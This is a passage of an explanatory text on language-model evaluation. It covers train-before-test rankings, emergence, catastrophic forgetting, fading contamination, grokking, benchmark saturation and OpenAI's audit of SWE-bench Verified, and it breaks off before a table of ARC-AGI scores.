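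The newer models kept a significant lead on the hardest problems in MATH and on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The researchers suspected that their training data, in which most questions had four options, were a poor match for MMLU Pro. When they cut its questions down to four options, the lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The drop is small, though, and the newer models may simply be better at hard questions.

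### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, but scores climb quickly once models pass a certain scale. Researchers call this emergence. It makes forecasting difficult because small models' scores don't indicate how larger models will perform.

Practice on the task changes where the climb begins. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several stages of the extra training:

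| Training examples | Compute at which scores rise above guessing | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

R² measures how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line explains when we plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy began to climb at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters) without practice, and at about the scale of Pythia 410M (410 million parameters) after practice on 64,000 examples.

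The smaller models apparently already had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it in a multiple-choice test. Part of the sudden jump on MMLU therefore came from models learning the format from ordinary text.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer another explanation for emergence, the choice of metric. Counting only right answers can hide a model's gradual progress towards them. The Brier score uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so it can improve before the model starts getting answers right. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise on MMLU with the Brier score, so the metric can't be the whole explanation there.

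The extra training lowered the threshold by a factor of about 23 but didn't remove it. Anyone who uses the models as they are will also still see the jump. Forecasters may be able to predict a large model's score better if they first train small models on the task.

### One ranking across 24 benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. (The lead researcher is not the Zhang of the GSM1k study.) They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 trained models.

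They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks typically ranked about 24% of the 1,830 pairs of the 61 models in opposite orders before the training, and 12% after it.

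Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum explained 70% of the variance before the training and 86% after. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74% to 93%.

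The factor also rises with pretraining compute, much as Kearns's shared factor rose with model size. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement probably comes from large models outperforming tiny ones at everything. The size range can't explain why agreement improved, since the models were the same before and after. But agreement might well be lower among models of similar size, which are usually the ones people need to choose between.

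The extra training might also have made the benchmark rankings agree by making the models more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen, and ranked the models by how well they predicted it before the extra training. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (τ = 0.78), so the differences between them seem to have existed before the training. The agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that had been through instruction tuning, which tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

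The choice of benchmarks probably favours the method somewhat. The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of problems during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The results therefore apply to tasks where this kind of training works.

### Preparing models without a training set

Many benchmarks, including the AIME, have no official training set, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

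Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. A model first practises on that question with reinforcement learning, mainly to learn the format. It then attempts each of the benchmark's questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The model never sees the correct answers to these questions.

Wang and Heckel gave the same training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. Afterward, the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

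However, Shao and colleagues raised this model's MATH-500 score even with random rewards, and Wu and colleagues found signs that it had memorised many of the questions. The training may therefore have helped the original model recall answers, which would also close the gap.

Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested them on both halves, and the scores were nearly equal. This makes it unlikely that the models had overfitted to the questions they practised on, but Qwen may have memorised questions from both halves in pretraining. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which is harder to explain by memorisation. The original 27-point lead is also uncertain, because it comes from scores that different teams published, and some of it may be due to differences in test conditions.

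### Potential and present performance

Neither of the two large studies included the leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. Evaluators can't train these commercial models without the maker's permission, and some companies make training difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that the company is then at fault, but an outside evaluator still has no result to publish.

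The computing time required is another obstacle. For their main study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to train the models and about 400 to test them. The results also may not apply to today's leading models, which have had far more reinforcement learning than the base models in these studies. Training them for a few passes over short worked examples might damage what they learned from reinforcement learning.

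Even where the method works, it measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which is how well it can do after being adapted to a task. This is useful to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records. But a company that will use a model without further training needs to know its current performance, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both.

### Should skill from preparation count?

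Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it is legitimate for developers to prepare their models for a type of task, but that comparisons are misleading until every model has had the same preparation. They compare this preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

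François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued more radically in 2019 that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill at a task as they like. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. ARC Prize uses this argument to reject a popular definition of general AI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work.

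Many users would disagree with both, because they care about what a system can do now and not how it learned to do it.

We can apply all three views to the Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models in the 2025 study. Every Pythia model scored at chance level on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pretraining, did much better. After equal training, both families followed about the same trend with compute.

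Even someone who cares only about present performance needs a test in the format they will use. A user who wants answers to multiple-choice questions should choose Qwen, but most people ask open questions, and the newer models' average lead on MMLU disappeared when the models no longer had to choose from a list of answers.

In Hardt's view, neither family is better than the other for the same compute. This conclusion is right for a developer who wants a model to train further, or for a researcher comparing pretraining methods. But Qwen's advantage is real for a user, because a Pythia model without the added preparation would still be guessing.

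Both families look poor on Chollet's view, because a person can learn to answer with a letter from one sentence of instructions, while the smaller models needed thousands of examples. Equal preparation fixes the amount of training and compares the final scores, so it doesn't measure how quickly a model learns. Evaluators could measure that by counting how many examples each model needs to reach a given score on a task that is new to all of them. Such a task would be hard to find, since developers rarely publish their pretraining data.

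Chollet's definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The second problem is more serious in practice because developers can train their models on such puzzles.

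Chollet's argument also matters less for judging whether a model has become more capable. A model that learned to fix bugs from a million examples, and can now fix bugs in unfamiliar software, has gained a capability even if it learned inefficiently. The inefficiency matters for predicting how well the model will handle work it wasn't prepared for.

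## Retesting after further training

Psychologists retest people after a delay because people forget over time. But if a language model's weights stay fixed and evaluators run it in the same harness a year later, it will do as well as before, apart from random variation.

Evaluators can test whether a model retains a skill by retesting the skill after developers have trained the model on something else, since a model does not forget just because time passes. They can also check whether answers the model memorised early in training fade as training continues. Some agents keep what they learn in written notes instead of in the weights, and evaluators can test whether those notes help with later tasks.

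### What new training overwrites

Training a model on a new task changes parameters that its old skills depend on, so it can damage those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and measure it by testing the model on a range of old tasks before and after the new training.

How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source, and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The researchers tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell as the model improved at the new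 task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(*y*) log[π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, π(*y*) is the trained model's probability, and the sum is over all possible answers. If training changed nothing, the result is zero.

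In their simplest experiment, a small network learns to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose it sees an unclear even digit. These invented figures show two ways it could learn to be right 99% of the time:

| | Answers "2" | Answers "4" | Answers an odd digit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
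| Rewarded for any even digit | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Trained to copy the label "2" | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 |

Both methods work equally well, but copying one label changes the network far more. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the actual experiment and 71% for the language models. When the researchers chose the labels that required the smallest change, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

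Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, but this doesn't seem to be what protects old skills, because a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved them about as well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage to training on the model's own output, and suggests that output sampled at the start of each pass through the data is recent enough to preserve old skills.

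The theory is less complete than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the original model π₀ as measured by KL(π‖π₀), but this measure predicted forgetting slightly less well than KL(π₀‖π). They don't know why a large change on the new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds that one theoretical comparison of the two methods gave them different targets, only one of which included the old behaviour.

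### Counting lost answers

An average score can hide forgetting if a model forgets some correct answers but learns others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. It covers 12 benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and training.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but has lost 60 answers and gained 60 others. Some of the 60 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that a model loses this way as

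(1 − *a*₁)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracy before and after training and *k* is the number of options. In the example this is 0.2/3 × 0.2, or 1.3%, so luck explains 13 of the losses and forgetting explains 47.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model will get only 20% of its lucky guesses wrong the second time, the same as its overall error rate. If it still doesn't know those answers, it will get 75% of them wrong. About 50 of the 67 or so lucky guesses would then become losses, leaving only about 10 losses to attribute to forgetting. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the original model twice and counting how many answers change without any training.

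Most of the forgetting was low to moderate, a finding that is more believable because the method tends to overstate forgetting. Losses were larger for questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training that started from a base model usually brought large gains in mathematics and logic with little forgetting elsewhere. Models trained on a narrow set of programming data forgot more than those trained on a broad mixture.

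Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not. The methods are easier to compare in the Shenfeld experiments because both started from the same model and used the same prompts. Harmon and colleagues compared published models that differ in many other ways, so their results better reflect what happens in practice.

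Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how models answered. When the options were numbers, one family of programming models gave the number instead of the option's letter. Other models put the answer inside Python code, where grading software could miss it.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A similar problem caused a well-known false alarm. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

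Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version could reliably tell primes from composites. Even when a model seemed to work through the problem, it often listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

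Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability *q*, whatever the number, and a share *s* of the test numbers are prime. Its expected score is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)

If every number is prime, *s* is 1 and the score equals *q*, so a change in how the model tends to answer looks like a collapse in ability. If half the numbers are prime, the score is 50% whatever the value of *q*. The 2.4% score should have been a warning, because a model that had only lost the ability and guessed at random would still get about half the answers right.

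The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting quotation marks around its code, which stopped it from running.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that models acquire their capabilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly affects whether the models show them. That explains the prime number case well, but it is less reliable as a rule today because developers get many of their largest gains from later training. A change in behavior can also cause problems for users. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that people needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability from GPT-4, and that software written around the old prompts might stop working.

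### Do memorised answers fade?

If further training erased memorised answers but left skills intact, developers could separate the two by training a model for longer and retesting it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied how quickly such answers fade. They trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with the answers, into the training data. They repeated some questions more often than others and kept 10,000 out entirely for comparison. These are the scores of two of the models, in per cent:

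| Model size (parameters) | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount an influential 2022 study recommended. Many newer models train on far more, which leaves much more time to forget. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on over 200 tokens per parameter.

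The researchers inserted the questions during one stretch of the smallest model's training, then continued with new text to see how the memory faded. After another 20 tokens per parameter, the model still did better on the questions it had seen. After 100, this advantage had disappeared, even on questions it had seen 144 times. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage never disappeared completely. Questions spread evenly through training left the strongest memory, stronger even than questions seen mostly near the end.

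Forgetting also occurred in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Training it on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its scores by an average of 17 points. The researchers then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of that gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. After *T* steps, the share of an earlier update that remains is about

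(1 − γλ)^*T*

where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only 5% is left after 100,000 steps. From a calculation of this kind, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is a rough guide, because an early update also influences the later ones.

A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found less complete forgetting. Questions seen 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after the same amount of further training. Oddly, so did the questions repeated least, but not those in between. The researchers suspect that some groups of questions were easier to begin with, which might also explain the result for 144 repetitions.

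A model may still remember test questions after they stop raising its score. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions near the start of a long training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as uncontaminated versions. The researchers then trained both on other questions from the same benchmarks, and the contaminated models moved ahead by 2 to 4 points in almost every case. On GSM8K the standard error of such a gap is nearly 2 points if we treat the scores as independent, so no single result is strong evidence, but the results are more convincing together because nearly all of them favor the contaminated models.

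After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also led on related benchmarks, though by a smaller margin, so the leaked questions may have taught them something useful.

Fine-tuning doesn't always bring memorised answers back. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that extensive fine-tuning of GPT-2, an older model, on programming tasks removed the effect of leaked questions, while a little fine-tuning left it visible. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), models that had seen more than 10 copies of a mathematics test became worse at predicting its solutions after they trained on similar problems. In 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning improved predictions on altered problems that the models had never seen. Some of these models therefore did worse on the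 public test because they were forgetting its solutions, even though their underlying skill was improving.

Further training can overwrite a real skill and leave memorised answers intact, so whether a gain lasts does not by itself show whether it was real. Persistence still matters if a company plans to train a model further and needs it to keep its old skills. To check, evaluators can test the model on both public and fresh items before and after the extra training. If its score drops from 80% to 72% on the public items but stays at 70% on the fresh ones, it has probably lost memorised answers and kept its skill. If both scores fall by 8 points, it may have lost some skill or just changed how it answers.

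### Learning kept in a file

A model can also learn without any change to its weights. It retains what it learns in a conversation only as long as the harness keeps the text, but an agent can save its lessons in a file and load them later. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning on 240 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

The tasks come in 24 groups, each set in one simulated business with its own rules, such as when an invoice expires. An agent works through five training tasks and writes what it has learned to a file. A new agent then loads the file and attempts five different tasks from the same business. Each training task reveals only some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways, so copying an earlier answer isn't enough.

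The researchers compared untrained agents with agents that received the correct answers to the training tasks, only the scores of their own attempts, or no feedback. Every kind of training raised scores, by 2.6 to 16.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 50.6% to 67.1% after it saw the correct answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 5.2 points from the same training. A model that was given all the rules scored 91.6%, so the agents had failed to learn or apply many of them. Since even agents without feedback improved, part of the gain probably came from becoming familiar with the databases.

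The size of these gains partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only task groups in which a test agent improved by about 10 to 30 points after seeing the correct answers. That agent used GPT-5.5, so this selection nearly guaranteed a gain like the 15.1 points GPT-5.5 shows in the main results. The differences between models are more informative than the size of the gains.

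Lessons from one business were less useful in another. With files based on correct answers, scores fell in five of six such tests, by up to 5 points. Files based on the agent's own scores did better, with gains of up to 6.5 points and a worst loss of 1 point. But these tests used only three groups with five test tasks each, so the difference may be due to chance.

GDPevo tests transfer more than retention, because the agents learn nothing else between training and the test. A retention test would have an agent add lessons from several other businesses to the same file and then return to the first. The file would keep the earlier lessons in the meantime, both good and bad. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent applied its rules where they didn't hold and did worse than it had with no file.

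## Reading plateaus, ceilings and jumps in scores

A retest gives evaluators two scores to compare, but they often have a longer record, such as a student's weekly results or the best benchmark score in each month. A flat stretch in that record looks like the limit of someone's ability, and a sudden rise looks like a breakthrough or a leak. Psychologists have argued about such curves for more than a century.

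### Plateaus in human skill

In the 1890s, Bryan and Harter studied how telegraph operators improved at sending and receiving Morse code. Learners got steadily better at sending, but their receiving speed could stall for weeks before it rose again. *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899) explained this by a hierarchy of habits, in which a learner first recognises letters, then words, then phrases. In this account, a learner on the plateau is still making the lower habits automatic, and speed rises once that leaves enough attention for longer units. Expert operators could write down a message while lagging as many as 15 to 20 words behind the clicks.

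*Plateaus and Asymptotes* recounts that other psychologists doubted such plateaus were real. It distinguishes a plateau, which a learner can leave, from an asymptote, a level that performance approaches but never passes. The two look the same while a score is flat.

Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, argue that a plateau can reflect the limit of a person's method rather than of the person. Someone who tries a better method may do worse at first, then leap above the old level once the method works. SF, a student who learned to recall very long strings of digits, said at one point that he had reached his limit. The next day he began to turn digits into running times.

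Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, followed nine students through 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress, a video game in which the player flies a ship and shoots at a fortress. The players' average score rose smoothly, but no individual improved that way. Averaging can hide jumps. If ten players each jump from 20 points to 80, one player per hour, their average rises by a steady 6 points an hour.

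One player's score was flat from the 15th to the 18th hour, fell in the 19th and jumped in the 20th. In the 19th hour the player's flying and accuracy got worse, as they might on an off day, but the player destroyed as many mines and fortresses as before. Destefano and Gray traced the jump to a new method. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine, and the fortress is invulnerable while a mine is on the screen. The player learned to weaken the fortress, hold fire until the mine appeared, shoot the mine and then destroy the fortress within a second. These quick double kills held steady in the 19th hour and rose sharply in the next two.

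Destefano and Gray infer that the player spent the bad hour practising a flight path that suited the new method. This is plausible, but they chose that hour for the shape of its score curve and then looked for an explanation. A tired player can also have a bad hour just before a good one. The count of double kills is better evidence than the score curve because it shows what the player did differently.

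A dip in scores doesn't always lead to a leap. The same player had once tried to destroy the fortress so quickly that mines never appeared, but scored about 20% lower than usual and gave up the idea after one game. Avoiding dips can also limit improvement. Rahman and Gray, in *SpotLight on Dynamics of Individual Learning*, found that players who insisted on keeping their existing strengths sometimes got stuck at a level they could have passed.

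### Grokking

A neural network can also leave a plateau after a very long time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed how large it was. The researchers trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half.

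The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On equations left out of training, its accuracy stayed close to chance, about 1%, until around step 100,000. By about a million steps it was nearly perfect on those too. Power and colleagues call this late success grokking.

The flat part of the curve did not show what would happen next. At step 10,000, an evaluator would have seen near-perfect answers on the training equations and failure on new ones, and would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised. With another operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks also learned the training equations but failed on the rest, even when they trained on 95% of the table. They did not improve within the limit of 100,000 steps, though a longer run might have ended differently.

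The length of a plateau is also a poor guide to the skill that follows it. Networks trained on part of a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects eventually reached the same near-perfect accuracy with different amounts of training data, but they took much longer with less. When they trained on 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less data raised the typical time by 40–50%. At that rate, reaching the same accuracy takes five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%.

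Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between what reduces errors on the training data and what reduces them on new data. A network with large parameters can fit the training equations perfectly but fail on others until its parameters slowly shrink to a suitable size. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters, helped in Power and colleagues' experiments, but their million-step run used none, so grokking doesn't require it. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) points out that the delay is most marked when the training data are barely sufficient for the network to generalise. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites about twenty papers on grokking, with explanations that range from the efficiency of a network's internal circuits to noise in training.

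Grokking gives little reason to expect that a language model which has memorised a benchmark will master the skill with further training. At Power and colleagues' usual batch size, a million steps would have trained the network on each equation in its training set more than 100,000 times, while language models are trained on most of their text only a few times. *Omnigrok* also found a weaker effect on more realistic data, such as images and film reviews, and only in an unusual set-up.

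The experiment shows why we can't identify a skill from the shape of a curve. Leaked answers could make a score jump just as suddenly, and so could learning a question format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with MMLU. The late rise in Power and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of skill because the network had never trained on the equations used to test it. Some of the networks also had an internal structure that suited the task. One trained on addition modulo 97, which wraps around like a clock, had arranged the numbers in a circle.

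### Why a benchmark score stops rising

A plateau in the best scores on a benchmark can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | What is happening | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of ability | Models can't solve the remaining items | Experts confirm that the items are sound and that people can solve them |
| An exhausted shortcut | Models have gained all they can from leaked items or surface cues | Scores drop on fresh or altered items |
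| Faulty items | The scorer rejects right answers | Experts audit the answer keys and scoring |
| Too few hard items | The best models solve nearly everything | A harder test of the same skill separates them |

A score can plateau because a shortcut is exhausted. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have leaked, and the best models can solve 60% of its items without having seen them. One of these models that has memorised the leaked half scores 50 + 30 = 80%. Seeing the leaked items again can't raise its score, which stays at 80% until its skill improves. A group of models that could solve 80% of the items without memorisation and had stopped improving would produce the same flat line.

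### How common is saturation?

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

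To measure saturation, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a benchmark with *n* items:

index = exp[−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²]

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*]

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

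That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top score on a 400-item benchmark is 90% and the fifth is 86%. Their formula treats the 400 items as 20, so the standard error is about 10 points and the index is 0.86, which counts as high. With the usual standard error of 2.3 points, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low.

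When the researchers tried both versions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out the second half of their definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models that all score 30% would make a benchmark look highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are hard to separate in practice.

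Their most surprising claim is that private test sets offer no protection against saturation, since public and private benchmarks were saturated to a similar degree. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of those four were among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks. Even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, so we can learn very little from the lack of a difference.

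Saturation is also a poor way to judge a private test set, whose main purpose is to keep answers out of training data. Models that master a skill will saturate a private test of it even if the answers never leaked. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that saturation can be good news when the benchmark is valid.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including contamination and wrong answers.

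### A score that is too high

Wrong answer keys put a limit on how well an honest solver can do. Suppose 6 of a benchmark's 100 answer keys are wrong. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 94, because the scorer rejects six right answers. A model that scores 97 must therefore have given the wrong answer that the key expects at least three times. In general, if a model gets *s* of *n* items marked correct and *k* of the keys are wrong, then

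wrong keys matched ≥ *s* − (*n* − *k*)

This is a minimum. If the model also missed two of the 94 sound questions, it must have matched five wrong keys.

A model can match a wrong answer key without having memorised it. On a test with four options per question, a model that guessed on all six faulty questions would match the key on three or more about 17% of the time. A model might also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, for example by falling for a trap in the wording. Evaluators can give the six questions to capable people and to models that are unlikely to have seen the benchmark. If they nearly always give the correct answer while the high-scoring model gives the key's answer, memorisation is the best explanation.

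A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out a benchmark-specific shortcut either. A model that scores 90 could have matched all six wrong keys and missed ten sound questions.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated the plateau. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

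In 49 of these, the hidden tests enforced a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining seven had other problems.

If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% was below this ceiling, so the score alone doesn't show that any model had memorised a fix. A score of 90%, or 450 tasks, would have to include at least 32 of the flawed ones.

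Even such a score would be weaker evidence than a match with a wrong answer key. A test that requires a particular function name rejects many correct solutions, but a model can sometimes choose that name by following the project's conventions, so 83.6% is not a strict ceiling. It could also be too high, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. We also can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, and those were especially likely to be flawed.

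The flaws make the plateau ambiguous. A model that scores 80.9% passed about 405 tasks. If it passed none of the 82 flawed ones, it solved about 97% of the rest and had little left to gain. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If the model that scored 80.9% also passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it solved only about 89% of the rest and had more room to improve.

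OpenAI found more direct signs of memory in GPT-5.2's reasoning. The tests for one task, taken from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and included it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce a fix or the exact details of a task description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the fixes and could have revealed them, but another model checked for this, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

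This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they had memorised or how much their scores would drop without that memory. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a gain of a few points near the top could come from memory, skill or luck with badly specified tests. OpenAI competes with the other two companies on this benchmark, but it says it first noticed the problem in its own models.

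### What a harder test reveals

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, which later audited that benchmark too. Scores on a new test often start low and climb steeply. Koretz and colleagues saw scores drop and then recover when a school district changed its mathematics test, but the recovery didn't carry over to the old test.

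The ARC-AGI benchmarks show an even larger drop and rise. In ARC-AGI-1's coloured-grid puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Models did badly on it for years. In slides about their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use it as an example of stagnation, which can end when developers find a new approach. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with the interactive games described earlier, and every model scored below 1% on it at release.

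These are the scores of three models on the first and third versions, in per cent. They come from ARC Prize, except for GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-1, which OpenAI reported:

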